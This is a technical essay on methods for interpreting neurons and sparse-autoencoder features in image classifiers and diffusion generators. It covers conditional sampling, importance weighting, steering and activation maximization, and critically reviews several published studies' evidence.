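A researcher can guard against most of these problems by generating more images and measuring more activations. The control that takes the least compute is a set of unguided images from the same seeds, which shows what the generator would have produced anyway. Repeating the search with a second generator, preferably one trained on different images, shows which properties of the images depend on the first generator. Two generators trained on web photographs will both place sleds on snow, so it also helps to compare against a method with a much weaker prior, such as MACO.

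The activation should stay within the range that real images produce. Zhou and colleagues tuned their methods to the activation level of the four highest-activating photographs. An equally reasonable target is the range between the 99th percentile and the maximum for natural images. If the picture's subject changes once the activation exceeds that range, the stronger version probably shows something that rarely appears in the feature's inputs. The activation should also stay high under small crops, shifts and added noise.

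Measuring the images on a second target model also helps, but this works better for neurons in a brain than for features in a network. Two digital twins predict the same neuron, so an image that activates it in only one of them is suspect. Separately trained image encoders have no units in common, so a researcher would first have to find a feature in the second encoder that responds to the same photographs.

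The most important check uses real images that played no part in the search. Suppose the guided images for a "water" neuron all show foam. The researcher can collect new photographs of foamy water, such as breaking waves, of calm water, and of foam without water, such as soapsuds, and measure a(x) for each group. If foamy water doesn't activate the neuron more than calm water does, the foam in the guided images came from the generator or from a weakness in the target model. If soapsuds activate the neuron as much as breaking waves do, it responds to foam and was mislabeled as a "water" neuron.

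## Features inside the image generator and its own samples

Guidance combines a generator, which supplies realistic images, with a target model that contains the feature. When the feature is inside the generator, one model is enough. A researcher can generate images as usual, record the feature's activation while each one forms, and keep the images for which it was active. This method needs no gradient or description of the feature, and it doesn't change the images the generator produces.

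### Sampling conditional on a feature

Each run of the generator produces an image x, along with a value of the feature at every step and every position of the grid. The researcher has to reduce these values to one number A, such as the highest value across all positions at a chosen step. The images that activate the feature then follow the conditional distribution

p(x | A ≥ θ) = p(x, A ≥ θ) / P(A ≥ θ)

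where θ is the chosen threshold, p(x, A ≥ θ) is the probability that a run produces x and reaches the threshold, and P(A ≥ θ) is the share of all runs that reach it. To sample from this distribution, one generates images and discards those whose runs stay below θ. Guidance only approximates its target distribution, but here every image that remains is an exact sample.

The choice of denoising step affects the result because a feature may act early, late, or throughout. Much of what a layer represents at one step carries over to the next, so Yeung and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the layer's values at each recorded step from those at the previous one. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the values at the first step and the prediction errors at later steps. For 64% of the resulting features, at least three fifths of the change occurred between two neighbouring recorded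 steps, compared with 4% of features from an SAE trained on the unprocessed values.

To check the timing, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. The five features that changed most identified the right point 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The method shows when a feature acts, but the researchers did not determine what each feature means or causes.

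A classifier computes the probability of each label for a given image, but it doesn't define a distribution over images, so it doesn't determine whether images of foam are common or rare. The phrase "the images that activate this neuron" therefore has no definite meaning until someone supplies a collection of photographs or a generator.

A generator trained on different data from a classifier can mislead us about what the classifier's neurons respond to. For example, a generator trained on general web images would rarely draw the watermark that the flower classifier's neuron responds to, so the samples that activate this neuron most would probably show something else. A second generator might lead to a different conclusion about the same neuron. A generator's own features avoid this problem, because its samples are the images those features operate on when people use the model.

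### What a prompt does to the sample

The drawback is that this can take many images. Suppose a hypothetical feature responds to foam and is active in 1 of 2,000 ordinary samples. Collecting 50 examples would then take about 100,000 images. A prompt such as "foam on the sea" makes the search much faster but changes which images it finds.

| | Ordinary samples | Samples from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
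| Share of images that activate the feature | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Images needed for 50 examples | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Sea foam, as a share of the examples | 60% | 97% |
| Waterfalls | 30% | 3% |
| Soap | 10% | 0% |

The prompt reduces the selection still needed from 11 bits to 4.3 bits. But anyone who looked only at the prompted examples would label the feature "sea foam". That label would pass the usual test, because new images of sea foam would activate the feature strongly, even though it leaves out 40% of the images that activate the feature in ordinary use.

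Importance weighting is the standard way to correct a biased sample. It gives each image the weight

p(x) / p(x | prompt)

so that images the prompt made more common count for less. In the example, sea foam that activates the feature appears in 0.03% of ordinary images and 4.85% of prompted ones, so its weight is about 0.006. For waterfalls the figures are 0.015% and 0.15%, which gives a weight of 0.1. Now take 100 prompted examples, of which 97 show sea foam and 3 show waterfalls. Multiplying by the weights gives totals of 0.6 and 0.3, which restores the correct ratio of two to one.

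The corrected mix is still wrong because it contains 67% sea foam, 33% waterfalls and no soap. Soap should make up 10%, but reweighting can't correct its share because there are no images of soap to weight. The share of waterfalls also depends on just three images.

A real generator might occasionally draw soap from this prompt. If that happened once in a million images, the researcher would have to generate a million images, on average, to find one, compared with only 20,000 using ordinary sampling. The weights are also hard to obtain, because a diffusion model doesn't output the probability of a finished image and estimating it takes a lot of extra computation. Sorting the images into kinds doesn't solve this, because the weight for each kind depends on how common it is in ordinary samples, which is what the researcher wanted to find out.

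Mixing prompted images with ordinary samples is safer. If half of all images are ordinary samples, every image is at least half as likely as it would be without the prompt, and no weight exceeds 2. Even a modest number of ordinary samples can be enough to detect that a prompt is too narrow. In the example, about five of 10,000 ordinary samples would activate the feature, and there is a 39% chance that at least one of those would show soap. Using several prompts with different subjects also helps, but only for kinds of image that somebody has thought of.

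Rare features cause the same difficulty in real studies. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated 10,000 images from captions with each of two generators and analysed a feature further only if it was active in at least 64 of them (0.64%). The foam feature, active in 0.05% of images, would be excluded. Across 30 SAEs, 41.3% of the 552,960 features passed. Many of the others were probably never active, but some may just be uncommon in images from those captions.

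### Ordinary samples also depend on prompts

For a generator that takes text, p(x) is itself an average over prompts:

p(x) = Σ_C π(C) · p(x | C)

Here C is the text embedding of a prompt, and π(C) is how often the researcher uses that prompt. A measured frequency such as "active in 1 of 2,000 samples" therefore depends on π as well as on the feature. If twice as many prompts mentioned waves, a feature for foam would seem more common, even though the generator had not changed.

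Yeung and colleagues used 50,000 captions of web images and strong classifier-free guidance, with a weight of 7.5 on the scale where 1 is ordinary conditioning. Xu and colleagues also used captions of web images, but their generators ran in a single step with guidance set to 0. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* examines a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that developers had fine-tuned on a collection of subjects in 50 art styles. One of the model's SAE features appears to respond to the foam of waterfalls, and an example prompt for it is "An Waterfalls image in French style". Images generated from prompts of this form would probably contain no soap, so they couldn't show whether the feature also responds to soap.

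Generators trained for classifier-free guidance accept an empty prompt. This seems more neutral, though people rarely use these models without a description, and it may leave some features inactive. For example, a feature in a cross-attention layer may need a particular word in the prompt. A reported frequency is therefore meaningful only alongside the prompts, the guidance weight and the steps at which the researchers recorded the feature.

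### Reading from the image and writing to it

Conditional sampling shows which images activate a feature. Steering shows how the output changes when the feature's direction is added, and activation maximization searches for the input that activates the feature most. The three methods can give different results, partly because of how an SAE is structured.

For each unit i, an SAE learns two separate vectors. The vector wᵢ determines when the unit is active. The vector dᵢ is what the unit contributes to the reconstruction, and steering adds a multiple of it to the layer's activations h:

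h′ = h + λ dᵢ

Training links the two vectors, because a unit improves the reconstruction only if it is active where dᵢ is needed. But the generator's later layers determine what dᵢ does to the image, and the SAE is not trained on their behaviour.

Suppose the foam feature is active wherever water contains small white specks. The later layers might use its direction to set how rough the sea is, so steering would produce bigger waves. In a picture of a desert, steering might add only grain. The input that activates the feature most might be a dense pattern of specks without water. All three results would be correct, but the label "foam" would fit only the images found by sampling.

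### Maximizing a feature of the generator

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Adam Szokalski and Mateusz Modrzejewski adapt activation maximization to the denoising network to find the input that most activates a feature. They call this method latent visualization by optimization (LVO).

The network receives a step number along with its input, so a search has to use a particular step. Making an image for each of the 1,000 steps would give too many to examine. Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran the model on its training set and counted, at each step, how often the feature was among the 20 most active. They selected up to three peaks in this count, at least 100 steps apart, and made an image for each.

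The search adjusts a latent z instead of pixels, because passing the gradient through the autoencoder as well would take about ten times as long and add checkerboard patterns. Before each update, LVO mixes the latent with fresh noise, as in the generator's training, so that the network gets the amount of noise it was trained on for the chosen step. The added noise improved some images and made others worse, so the researchers tried the search with and without it for each feature and reported the better result.

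LVO depends on its starting image, which the generator produces while being steered with the same feature at the steps where that feature is normally active. Starting from random noise instead produced meaningless high-frequency patterns for every feature tested.

Two penalties keep the latent within the range that the decoder can handle. Latents in this model usually have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, and the decoder turns values beyond 3 or −3 into glaring colours. The penalties are

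mean of max(0, |z| − 3)²

|mean(z)| + |s(z) − 1|

where s(z) is the standard deviation. LVO also shifts, rotates and rescales the latent slightly before each update and weakens the high frequencies in the gradient. A search takes 100 updates, or about a minute.

The researchers compared SAE features with raw channels of the same layer. The table shows the four main cases.

| Feature | What the optimised images show | Highest activation | Activation in normal use |
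|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | Eyes, noses, paws, fur and feathers | 14.3 | 3 to 5 |
| Raw channel 1214 | Butterfly shapes at one step, noise at the other two | 11.7 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| SAE feature 9984 | Strokes running from top left to bottom right | 10.6 | Up to 3 or 4 |
| SAE feature 10331 | A human figure at two of three steps | 6.7 | |

SAE feature 9984 is the best evidence for the method. The dataset images that activate it share no object or texture, only an arrangement along the same diagonal. Szokalski and Modrzejewski say this is hard to notice from those images alone, whereas the optimised images show it at every step they tried. A person who wrote prompts from captions of the dataset images would be even less likely to find it, because captions mostly list objects. The steered images showed no consistent diagonal, so steering didn't reveal the pattern either, and the diagonal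 in the optimised images did not come from the starting image.

SAE feature 10331 reached its highest activation at the step where it was least often active. At another step, the search reached an activation of only 1.8, and the images still resembled the plain starting image. How often a feature is active at a step therefore poorly predicts how high its activation can go.

High activation doesn't separate the good results from the bad ones. The researchers conclude that the search had found artificial patterns for the raw channels because the channels far exceeded their normal range. But SAE feature 9984 reached about 2.7 times its normal maximum, close to the 2.9 times for channel 25. The only difference is that the SAE images look coherent. The evidence that channel 25 is polysemantic is also weak. All the dataset images that activate it show animals, so it could have a single, broad meaning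 such as animal fur and faces.

The researchers attribute any difference between raw channels and SAE features to the SAE, but they also used a different steering strength and different penalties for each type, chosen by how the images looked. These settings can change what the images show. With weak settings, SAE feature 14 produced a muddy texture like a crowd, and with stronger ones it produced cables. The cables match the dataset images, so the second result is probably better, but without those images someone would have had to guess which result to trust.

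All the evidence comes from one layer of one fine-tuned model, and the researchers judged the images only by eye. They say they covered the first 30 raw channels and the first 30 SAE features, yet three of the four cases in the table are numbered much higher. The examples may therefore be the clearest of a larger set.

A researcher could test the diagonal interpretation by mirroring the images that most activate SAE feature 9984, adding the right amount of noise and measuring the feature's activation again. Mirroring reverses the diagonal but preserves the colours, textures and objects. If the activation fell in most of the images, the feature would depend on the diagonal's direction rather than on what the images contain.

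### Steering with labels taken from activating images

Most labels for SAE features come from the images that activate them. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of a 12-billion-parameter generator. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the most activating images for each feature, with the active regions painted blue, and asked it what the images had in common. Gemini then judged whether individual images fitted the resulting label. This tests whether the label describes the activating images, but not whether it describes the effect of steering.

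When Shabalin and colleagues added a feature's direction to part of the image, the effect often matched the feature's label, but only if the prompt was related to it. A feature for anime style changed the output for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". They suggest that a feature in a later layer has little influence unless earlier layers have already built something related to it. Steering at every step caused visible artefacts, so they steered only the first five of seven steps.

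D-Scope provides a numerical test, and it does so without written labels. For each feature, Xu and colleagues cropped the area around the strongest response in each generated image and kept the 64 crops with the highest activations. SigLIP 2, which represents images and text in a shared space much as CLIP does, turned each crop into a vector eⱼ. The feature's position in this space is the weighted average

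v = Σⱼ aⱼ eⱼ

rescaled to length 1, where aⱼ is the activation for crop j. To find a feature for "red dress", D-Scope compares the vector of that phrase with v for every feature and picks the closest. This can select a feature for dresses instead of one for red, so a second version first subtracts the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress".

The benchmark contains 1,000 cases, such as turning a green dress red or opening a closed umbrella. For each case, the generator produced one image, then a second from the same prompt and noise with the selected direction added within the object's outline. The score is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between that region and the requested change. For comparison, Xu and colleagues built a reference direction from the difference between the activations for the original prompt and for a prompt that asks for the change. The table gives the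 average scores, multiplied by 1,000, for 15 SAEs per generator.

| Generator | Whole phrase | Phrase minus object | Reference direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 |

A single feature, chosen using only the images that activate it, achieved between 69% and 82% of the reference score on average, and up to 86% with the best SAE. Subtracting the object raised the average score for all 15 SAEs on all three generators. Only the selected feature differed between the two versions, so the activating images contain information about the effect of steering. Changes to colour and texture worked better than changes to shape or state.

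The size of the effect is harder to judge. For each case, Xu and colleagues tried ten steering strengths and reported the one with the highest score. The highest of ten scores is likely to be above zero even for a useless direction, and the results include no randomly chosen features for comparison. They also used SigLIP 2 to select both the feature and the strength, and to compute the score. They tried the reference direction at the same strengths but did not use SigLIP 2 to select it, which gives the single features an advantage.

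Edits that matched the request better also didn't always change the rest of the image less. When D-Scope subtracted the object from the phrase, the area outside the object changed less for 14 of 15 SAEs on Nitro-1-PixArt, but more for all 15 on SANA. Xu and colleagues think this is because D-Scope selects a feature by what activates it, while the side effects depend on what the feature's direction adds to the model.

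### Labels taken from prompts, and from steering itself

Prompts can also supply the label. Xu and colleagues generated images of eight subjects in each of ten art styles and selected the feature most specific to each style. They then reversed and rescaled that feature during generation whenever its activation passed a threshold. A classifier failed to recognise the intended style in 53.8% of the resulting images from SANA-Sprint and 44.0% from Nitro-1-PixArt, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% when they used features selected for a different style.

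This control is more convincing than the red-dress benchmark because it shows the effect depends on using the right feature. The results come from the best SAE for each generator, chosen from those that largely preserved other styles and subjects, but that selection can't explain such a large gap. The label is less reliable for individual styles. Suppression on SANA-Sprint worked well for mosaics and hardly at all for neon lines, and on Nitro-1-PixArt it was the other way round.

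Olson and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling features from their steering effects. They trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, where features activate on words, not image regions. Using a set of captions, they kept only the features that respond to nouns, adjectives or adverbs, about 10% of the total. They then generated images with and without steering and had Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, list keywords for the differences. Labels such as "elderly", "neon" and "desert" describe what steering adds, at least in the four sample images used for each feature.

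To check the labels, they steered other images and measured their CLIP similarity to the prompt with and without the keyword. Over 100 pairs of prompts and keywords, adding the keyword raised the average similarity from 0.216 to 0.228, a statistically significant but small increase. Steering had lowered the similarity to the original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216, a drop four times as large. The published comparison doesn't include the similarity of the unsteered images to the prompt with the keyword added. If adding the keyword raised their similarity by the same amount, the increase would have nothing to do with steering.

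Olson and colleagues had both the words that activate each feature and the changes the feature causes, but they used the words only as a filter. Comparing the two would show directly how often an activating word predicts the feature's effect.

The effect can also change with the steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied language models and found features that were most active in passages where a model denies being more than an AI. At some strengths, steering with these features changed the writing style, producing a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another. They conclude that the features' labels describe when they are active, not what they cause. They also found three features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three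 reduced the output to placeholder text. Suppressing a feature may therefore seem to have no effect only because other features substitute for it.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend testing several strengths, both single features and groups of features, and random directions for comparison. The experiments by Shabalin and colleagues suggest that tests on image generators should also include prompts related and unrelated to the feature. The anime feature would then have one description of the images in which it is active and another of how it changes a cartoon at a given strength.
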